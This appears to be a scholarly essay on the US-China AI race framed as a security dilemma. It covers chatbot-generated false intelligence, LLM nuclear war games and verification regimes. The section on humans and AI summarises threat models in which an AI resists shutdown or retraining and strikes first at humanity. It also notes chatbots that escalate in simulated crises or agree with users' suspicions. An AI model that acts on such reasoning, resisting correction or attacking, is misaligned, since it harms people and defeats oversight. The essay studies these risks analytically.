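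They recommend that Washington deny AI technology to China as broadly as possible. China would then try harder to build its own, whether fear or ambition drove it, so the policy would make its motive even harder to identify.

On this evidence, the United States looks more ambitious than China in AI, while China looks more ambitious over Taiwan. A government can accept the status quo on one issue and be determined to overturn it on another, so it may make sense for Washington to reassure Beijing about superintelligence while remaining firm about Taiwan. But AI good enough to defend Taiwan would also alarm Chinese planners who worry about American dominance.

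### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson go further than Rendall and colleagues and deny that the competition is a race, because it has no finish line. They argue that ideas about AI spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI later overtook it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Faster American progress may therefore speed up China's progress too.

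This is a good argument against expecting a permanent victory, but a weaker one against a spiral, because an arms race can continue even when nobody can win it. In Richardson's equations, neither country can win, and both may go on arming without limit. Arbel and Tokson also accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead if the gains were exponential. They doubt the gains would be exponential, and expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, but a government that thinks they might be wrong still has a reason to race.

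### Profit as a motive

American developers would still try to overtake one another if every Chinese laboratory closed, because their products are similar enough for customers to switch easily. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading models change places in the rankings every month.

The AI industry nevertheless invokes China in arguments about regulation, as in the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote of the need for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues think some people who make such arguments believe them, while others may be exaggerating. They compare the industry with earlier interest groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and profited from making it seem larger.

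Chinese companies can profit from alarm as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the firm Jing'an had boasted on Chinese social media of tracking more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft within days. The boast may have been mainly advertising. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but still saw their rise as a national security concern.

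Profit can push companies towards confrontation or away from it. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants Washington to restrict those sales, and each would benefit from the policy it favours. Commercial pressure explains the repeated loosening of American export controls better than either fear or a determined bid for dominance does.

If American companies are driven mainly by profit, reassuring Beijing would not slow them down, but rules that bound all of them might. Fear of China then becomes the main argument against such rules, so profit and fear together can keep a race going that neither would sustain alone.

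### A chatbot's mistake and a Chinese ship

Governments increasingly use AI to help judge what rivals are doing, and a mistake can make a harmless rival look dangerous. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and that the military had made plans to intercept the ship.

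According to the CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, which came from an analyst at a special operations command. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

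All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying. Nobody can know whether boarding it would have led to fighting, and human analysts have also made grave errors about foreign weapons without AI. But if the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would have seen American troops seize a ship that did not hold the alleged nuclear cargo, and might reasonably have taken the allegation for a pretext.

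AI can add to such errors by checking more things. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries weapons components, and that a tool detects all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ships. If it checks 100,000 ships, it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, even though the tool classifies 99 per cent of ships correctly. An officer who sees a single alarm, without knowing about the other 1,098, could easily give it too much weight.

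Presentation may matter too. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter account of CNN's story, adds that the analyst used AI a second time to write up the claim as a standard intelligence report. If so, officers had little reason to suspect where the claim came from. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that even if humans keep control of nuclear launches, AI elsewhere in the system may give them false confidence in what they know.

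Checking the claims takes skilled people, who may be scarce. The Decoder describes another case, in which the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He recalled that by 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs.

Writers outside government also use AI for such judgements. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of their section on the current state of AI and that the section's ideas came from a conversation with the model. The section may still be right, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could strengthen suspicions they already have.

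### Nuclear crises with AI in command

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

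In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Average error about its opponent |
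|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | Very slightly overestimated aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | Overestimated aggression |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | Underestimated aggression |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents generated by the program, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive moves. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

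The errors in the last column match the two models of conflict. Gemini tended to see more aggression than there was, which is how a spiral begins. GPT-5.2 tended to expect restraint from opponents who were about to escalate. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A government that believes it has only months before a rival gains a decisive advantage would be giving its AI advisers a similar deadline.

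Understanding the security dilemma did not reliably prevent escalation. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it stepped back. In another game, it recognised a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign anyway, because it thought backing down would encourage every other rival.

These results are a poor guide to what AI would do in a real crisis. Payne ran only 21 games and acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. In some scenarios, the leader was told that an opportunity might not come again, so models could be expected to talk of seizing it. Newer models have replaced all three. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*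 (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how aggressive such models are. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. But in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing international disputes escalated only once in more than 700 decisions, and usually preferred to negotiate or match the other side's move. Those decisions were separate, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent's response turn after turn, and long contests may bring out aggression that doesn't appear in single decisions.

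Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both humans and models chose harsher actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. National security experts were sometimes less aggressive than models in a simulated US-China crisis.

Payne's models also never made a concession, even when they were losing, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender. An adviser that never concedes might do little harm against a Hitler, but it would be dangerous against a frightened rival who needed a safe way to back down. The games may have encouraged this behavior, since each ended with a winner and a loser.

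## Can humans and AI systems be caught in the same dilemma?

Some philosophers think that humans and an advanced AI system could drive each other into conflict much as two states can. Rendall and colleagues describe how this might happen before a system became superintelligent. People would fear that it was about to become more powerful than they were, and the system would expect them to try to shut it down while they still could. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. This could happen even if the system felt no fear, as long as it had goals of its own, predicted what people would do and acted to keep them from stopping it.

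In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) describes a situation in which humans and an AGI are vulnerable to each other, so that the AGI could come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Searching for ways to control an AGI might then bring about the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent. Totschnig argues that most writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility of such a dilemma and have worried instead that a system might carry out its assigned objective in a way its makers did not foresee.

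This has the form of a security dilemma, since a human precaution gives the system a reason to become dangerous. But that doesn't mean people should drop the precaution, because a system that would harm them anyway would gain if they did, just as Hitler gained from British conciliation.

### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein studies the problem using Fearon's model of war between states. He assumes AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals.

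Two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1. In a war, A has a probability p of winning everything, but the fighting destroys a fraction d. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would accept any deal that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6. Conflicting goals therefore lead to war only if something also prevents the two sides from making a deal or trusting each other to keep it.

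The two sides might disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no deal can give both that much. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there are no past wars to learn from, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume that AI can only be a docile tool would put their own chances close to 100 per cent. Each side would also have a reason to bluff.

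Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. As an invented example, suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left in both. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning in the first round but would have only a 10 per cent chance in the second.

| Arrangement | Humans receive | AI receives |
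|---|---|---|
| War in the first round | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Peace, with humans taking everything in the first round and bargaining again in the second | At most 1.28 | At least 0.72 |
| A binding promise that humans get three-quarters in both rounds | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Both sides prefer the promise to war, but once the AI is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise. Humans therefore do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresees this may try to strike first. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, peace would give them at least 1.56 and they would have no reason to attack. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability.

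Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself even a little. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage and could then demand more.

Goldstein also expects a war to be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both sides recognise the same line and have something similar to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. One of his suggestions for creating such lines is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. That might help contain a war, but it would also give a potential enemy a base.

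### How trade might make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a legal remedy. They begin with current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the courts and police will support the owner. Threatening the system with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

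In their model, an "attack" by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI includes anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Each cell gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, and reassurance alone can't help them. Rendall and colleagues describe a less bleak situation, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate.

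Salib and Goldstein show that giving AI a right not to be shut down is a fragile solution. Suppose the right makes people treat an obedient AI better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI will then obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and humans will go on exploiting it, since leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. But if an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey and humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, and the total of 4,000 is more than there is to divide. Humans would also always be tempted to take the right back, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

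Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack.

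Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that future trade is worth less than present trade, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. This is too optimistic, because if the chance that trade ends for good after each round is more than 0.06 per cent, even an unlimited number of rounds is worth less than 5,000 on average. With one bargain a day, that is about a 20 per cent chance per year. An AI that expected to outgrow its human partners within a few years might therefore still prefer to attack, although larger or more frequent bargains would change that.

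When trade is valuable enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which mistrust could still lead both sides to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that the large gains from trade favour peace. How strongly these gains favour peace depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading.

| Bargains each side expects | Value of peace | Confidence in the other side that peace requires |
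|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

In this model, rights create a security dilemma rather than remove one. Two players who would otherwise exploit each other now only fear each other, which is an improvement because fearful players can be reassured.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners, and none of these cases involved a partner that might soon have stopped needing the other.

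### How far the comparison with states holds

A government can't choose its rivals, but developers decide whether to build an AI system and what kind to build. They can also retrain a system whose goals turn out badly. If they could do this reliably, there would be no conflict for a treaty or a contract to settle. Goldstein replies that developers shape a system's goals only indirectly, through training, and that those goals may turn out differently in new situations. Salib and Goldstein add that even perfectly obedient systems could come into conflict if they served rival groups of people.

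These replies show that conflict is possible, not that it is likely. According to Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large threat to humanity's survival or that they pose none. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban on building dangerous systems might be wise if it were feasible, but their proposal is for a world in which developers build them anyway.

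A system may also lack any lasting aim. States usually want to survive, but an AI that cared only about finishing today's task would lose nothing if someone switched it off once the task was done. The earlier point that a system cannot achieve its goals once switched off applies only to goals it would still need to pursue. A system without such goals has little reason to resist being switched off or to value the promise of thousands of future bargains.

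The other party may be hard to identify. Salib and Goldstein treat many copies of a system as one player if they share the same goals and can coordinate. If the copies or their successors want different things, a bargain with one may not bind the rest. The human side is divided too, because a company that shuts down a system gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

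The most serious difficulty arises if AI becomes much stronger than humanity. One commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* pictured an AI disaster as a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with, and thought bargaining would be a small part of an ant's problem in surviving humans. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's similar example of people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant, though they neither dislike nor fear the ants. Such harm would not come from a security dilemma, and reassuring the stronger party would not prevent it.

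Salib and Goldstein answer that even a far more capable AI might find people worth hiring. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more. The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need, such as energy, because it could then gain more by taking their supply. The argument also shows only that the AI would gain something from trade, which could be less than what it could seize. Both papers limit their main claims to AI that still has something to lose in a war with humans.

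### Would rights reassure both sides or speed the shift of power?

An AI that can own property can grow rich and use its wealth to gain power. Salib and Goldstein reply that, for systems of moderate strength, conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights cannot make it more likely. At worst, rights would delay conflict until the AI was stronger.

Delaying conflict could still leave people worse off. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance of surviving a conflict now but only a 10 per cent chance later. If conflict is certain without rights, granting them improves humanity's chances if it cuts the probability of conflict below 44 per cent. If conflict is only 50 per cent likely without rights, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. The case for rights is therefore strongest if the prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point. Salib and Goldstein chose it partly because it is the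 hardest problem to solve, and they accept that other games might describe the situation better.

Another difficulty is that the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example earns computing time, which could help it become more capable. Each bargain might then shift power a little, as an agreement on self-improvement would. Salib and Goldstein would make rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to gain power over humans. They would also deny AI systems the right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely, since either could suddenly upset the balance of power. They oppose broad privacy rights as well, because these would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength, and Goldstein lists misjudged strength as a cause of war. These limits would reassure humans, but an AI that wanted to grow stronger might see them as an attempt to keep it weak.

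The two works differ slightly on political rights. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight each other. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation. Votes might protect an AI's property from ruinous taxes, but might mainly give it a larger share of public spending at other people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the basic rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them. Because people could exploit such systems instead, choosing to trade with them would be a credible signal of peaceful intentions. They also say that granting rights too early would carry little risk, because people would probably override them if AI systems did something frightening. That should reassure humans, but it weakens the signal, because an AI that understood it would know that its rights might disappear when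 it most needed them, as soon as people became afraid of it.

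## What can rivals do to stop the spiral?

Promises between governments are weak reassurance, because a government can take its promise back and an aggressor would make the same promises as a peaceful state. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) studies reassurance through costly signals. Peaceful states that distrust each other can use these signals to reach cooperation, as long as each gesture requires a bigger sacrifice than an aggressor would make just to fool its rival.

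Evan Montgomery pointed out in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a reassuring gesture large enough to convince a rival may leave the side making it exposed if the rival turns out to be aggressive. A smaller, safer gesture may not convince anyone.

An invented example shows when this happens. A government is considering cutting its army. If the cut wins its rival's trust, a peaceful government gains 60 points, mostly by saving money on arms, and an expansionist one gains 120, because it can later attack a rival that has relaxed. Each 1 per cent cut reduces either government's safety by e points, and the expansionist loses another 2 points in chances of conquest. The peaceful government is therefore willing to cut up to 60/e per cent of its army, and the expansionist would cut up to 120/(e + 2) per cent to appear peaceful.

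| Danger from each per cent cut (e) | Largest cut a peaceful state would make | Largest cut an expansionist would fake | Can any cut convince the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | Yes, if it exceeds 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | No |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | No |

Reassurance works here only if e is below 2. An ocean between the rivals lowers e, as does a second-strike capability or the ability to scrap offensive forces while keeping defensive ones.

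A gesture can reassure a rival even if expansionist states sometimes fake it. Suppose a rival thinks a state is 40 per cent likely to be peaceful, and peaceful states always make the gesture. If expansionist states fake it a quarter of the time, seeing it raises the rival's estimate to 73 per cent, which is enough for restraint in the original stag hunt. If they fake it half the time, the estimate rises only to 57 per cent.

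### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev began with a small concession in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, and the Soviet Union resumed testing about a year and a half later.

Gorbachev's later concessions were much larger. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Gorbachev also accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, and American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years.

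In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, without asking for anything in return. It would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO planners had feared a surprise attack by such divisions, so an aggressor would have wanted to keep them. Gorbachev could give them up at little risk because he still had about 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads.

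Kydd treats these concessions as a leading case of successful reassurance. Ronald Reagan seemed convinced by May 1988, when he said in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. But in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy. American doubts faded mainly after that autumn, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and lost the buffer that Soviet leaders had kept since 1945. This fits Montgomery's argument, since the most convincing gesture was also the one that gave up the most.

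Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth dispute that the concessions reveal much about Soviet intentions. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), they attribute the Soviet retreat largely to economic decline. If an ambitious Soviet leader would have had to make the same cuts, the cuts were poor evidence that Gorbachev was benign. Decline explains why he wanted to save money, but it explains less well why he let in inspectors or accepted such lopsided terms. NATO could feel safer without knowing his motives, because any Soviet leader was less able to attack with fewer tanks in Germany.

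Chinese leaders have reason to draw a different lesson from Gorbachev's speech. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, so they may see large concessions as dangerous even if the rival responds well.

### Can defences protect without threatening?

Governments could avoid some of this risk by building defences that don't alarm anyone. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence. He called this d/acc, or defensive acceleration; the d also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software.

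A missile shield makes it less risky for its owner to attack, while cleaner air in schools has almost no such effect. Repairs to shared software, like those from Project Glasswing, even protect the rival.

Defensive measures can still threaten rivals. A country that secretly vaccinated its population against a contagious germ could release it without infecting its own people, and a neighbour who found out would have good reason to be alarmed. Publishing the vaccine's design would remove most of the threat. Sharing also helps in cyber defence, where it is safer to share a repair than the tool that found the flaw.

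Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them publicly in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. Sharing the idea did little harm to the United States, since a lock on a Soviet warhead made nobody in America less safe. But Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) found that more complex safety technology is harder to pass on, because engineers have to work closely together and may reveal how the weapons themselves work.

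Sharing AI safety methods with a rival can also strengthen its military. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces the risk of losing control, so Washington would want Beijing to have it. But the same method would also make a Chinese military model more useful. Tests are easier to share, though a good test for hacking skill also shows how to get a model to use that skill.

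Time is another limit. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defences might come too late if superintelligence arrived soon. As a fallback, he suggested a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received three signatures from international bodies every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's machines. That would reassure both sides if all the chips had the feature, but a government with a secret stock of older chips without the feature would gain a great deal from the pause.

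### How much would inspections help?

An agreement to hold back is much safer if each side can discover cheating quickly. Suppose two countries agree to hold back for six months, and each will stop as soon as it catches the other cheating. Let f be the fraction of the six months that passes before a country discovers the cheating. With the payoffs from the earlier games, holding back requires a trust of at least 2f / (2 + f) in the stag hunt and 2f in the prisoner's dilemma.

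| When a country discovers cheating | Trust required in the stag hunt | Trust required in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the six months | 67% | No amount is enough |
| After three months | 40% | Certainty |
| After one month | 15% | 33% |

Monthly checks can therefore make restraint sensible even between governments that would each like to exploit the other. The calculation assumes the harm builds up evenly. If a cheater could gain a decisive advantage in two weeks, monthly checks would be far too slow.

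*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states that distrust each other could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They think states could verify many agreements without speculative technological advances, and that some would mainly require monitoring a fairly small number of large data centres. But much of the verification equipment still needs development and testing against people who try to defeat it.

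| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres and their approximate size | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is doing | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| Chip sales and factory records | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips and secret factories | Military orders and suppliers |
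| Location checks on chips | Chips that have moved from their declared site | Chips that never answer | The positions of sensitive data centres |
| Devices that watch network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one large job | Jobs that need little communication between chips | Clues to a model's size and design |
| Repeating samples of past work | False reports of what a chip was doing | Work on chips that nobody declared | Models and training methods |
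| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and the plans behind them | Small, loyal teams | Almost anything the staff know |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Only that chip can answer the message, and no signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

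In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify how chips are used to train AI models. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and their owners would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records.

Checking a small random sample of chips can catch a large violation. If 1 per cent of a country's chips took part in a forbidden training run, inspectors who sampled 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The odds are nearly the same whether the country owns a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If only 0.1 per cent took part, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 samples to raise it back to 95 per cent. Sampling cannot find chips that are missing from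 the list, so inspectors also need the factory records.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets very low limits on computing power. It would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, and ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At a typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to do that much work, so a hidden group below the limit would seem harmless at first. A fixed limit would slowly stop working as training methods improved, even if everyone obeyed it. If methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years the same group could get an equivalent result in about seven months.

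Changes in how companies train models have also made training harder to detect. Early language models learned in one enormous run on thousands of closely connected chips, and a device on the network could recognise such a run. Newer models do much of their learning by attempting tasks and receiving scores. These attempts look a lot like ordinary customer use, and developers can spread them across distant sites.

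Inspections can also create the insecurity they are meant to relieve. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to help an attacker. A list of Chinese data centres would be as useful to Americans planning sabotage as to inspectors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. The regulator may have wanted to push companies towards Chinese chips, but a government has good reason to distrust a tracking device designed by its rival.

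Some verification designs reduce how much each side must reveal. For example, rivals could jointly build a sealed facility that repeats a sample of each side's computing work and reports only whether the results match the records. Neither side would have to see the other's model, but both would have to trust the facility, including its chips. Building one is hard, and nobody has yet shown that it could withstand a state's best hackers.

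The United States and the Soviet Union faced a smaller version of the same problem in 1988, when they disagreed about how to measure underground nuclear explosions. Each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure a single blast. Two years later, both ratified a 1974 treaty limiting such tests. The United States and China could begin similarly, by each letting the other try out its instruments at one unimportant data centre. A failed trial would do little harm and would show which parts of the equipment didn't work.

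Verification can also lapse. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Could the leading companies slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Each could accurately say that its competitors would continue training.

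By September 2026 some of those laboratories were making their own proposals. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the proposals in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and attached conditions about China.

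A leader that slows down alone uses up its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If it works at half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead lasts a year. If it stops, the lead lasts six months. But Chinese companies learn from American models, so slower American progress may slow them too. If they fell to three-quarters speed while the Americans worked at half speed, the lead would last two years.

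A slowdown without any agreement could therefore give safety researchers some time, possibly more than its opponents expect, though it could not last indefinitely.

Beijing's view of a conditional offer to slow down will depend greatly on what the condition requires of China. If the offer is "We will slow down if you do, and both of us will accept inspections," a frightened Chinese government has a way to reduce the danger. But "We will slow down once export controls have made our lead secure" requires China to accept permanent inferiority first, and a fearful government would reject that as readily as an ambitious one. Because Amodei earlier hoped for an "eternal 1991," Chinese officials will suspect him of making the second offer even when he intends the first.

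A company's restraint is a costly signal to its competitors, since the company may lose customers, but it is a much weaker signal to a foreign government. The company could delay releases while it continues to train better models for its own use, and its government could give the work to someone else. To reassure Beijing, an American slowdown would have to cover internal models and military projects, and Chinese officials would need some way to check both.

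RAND's model of the race implies that companies would also find it easier to promise restraint now than to keep that promise as AGI gets closer. An agreement that includes inspections from the start would be more useful than one that delays them until both sides can see that AGI is close.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI in San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly (CCTV News, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026).

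Both governments gave up very little in the Lima statement. Neither seems to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and a promise to be prudent with military AI rules out nothing specific. China's nuclear promise was slightly more informative, because the United States had already made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither side can check the other's compliance. An inspector who could confirm that no software launches Chinese missiles would also learn how to disrupt the people who launch them.

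Chinese experts don't expect to solve this soon. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that verification problems and mistrust limit what China and the United States can do about AI and nuclear weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and then breaking nuclear operations into steps to identify where AI would be too dangerous. Having more signatories would make it more embarrassing to break the promise, but it wouldn't make it easier to check whether countries are keeping it.

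Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials first discussed it in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

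### What the incident channel could do

The channel costs little and could keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns in the same collection that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, China might think the break-in was deliberate. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, such mistakes cause lasting conflict when they go unrecognised, which a channel that identifies them could prevent.

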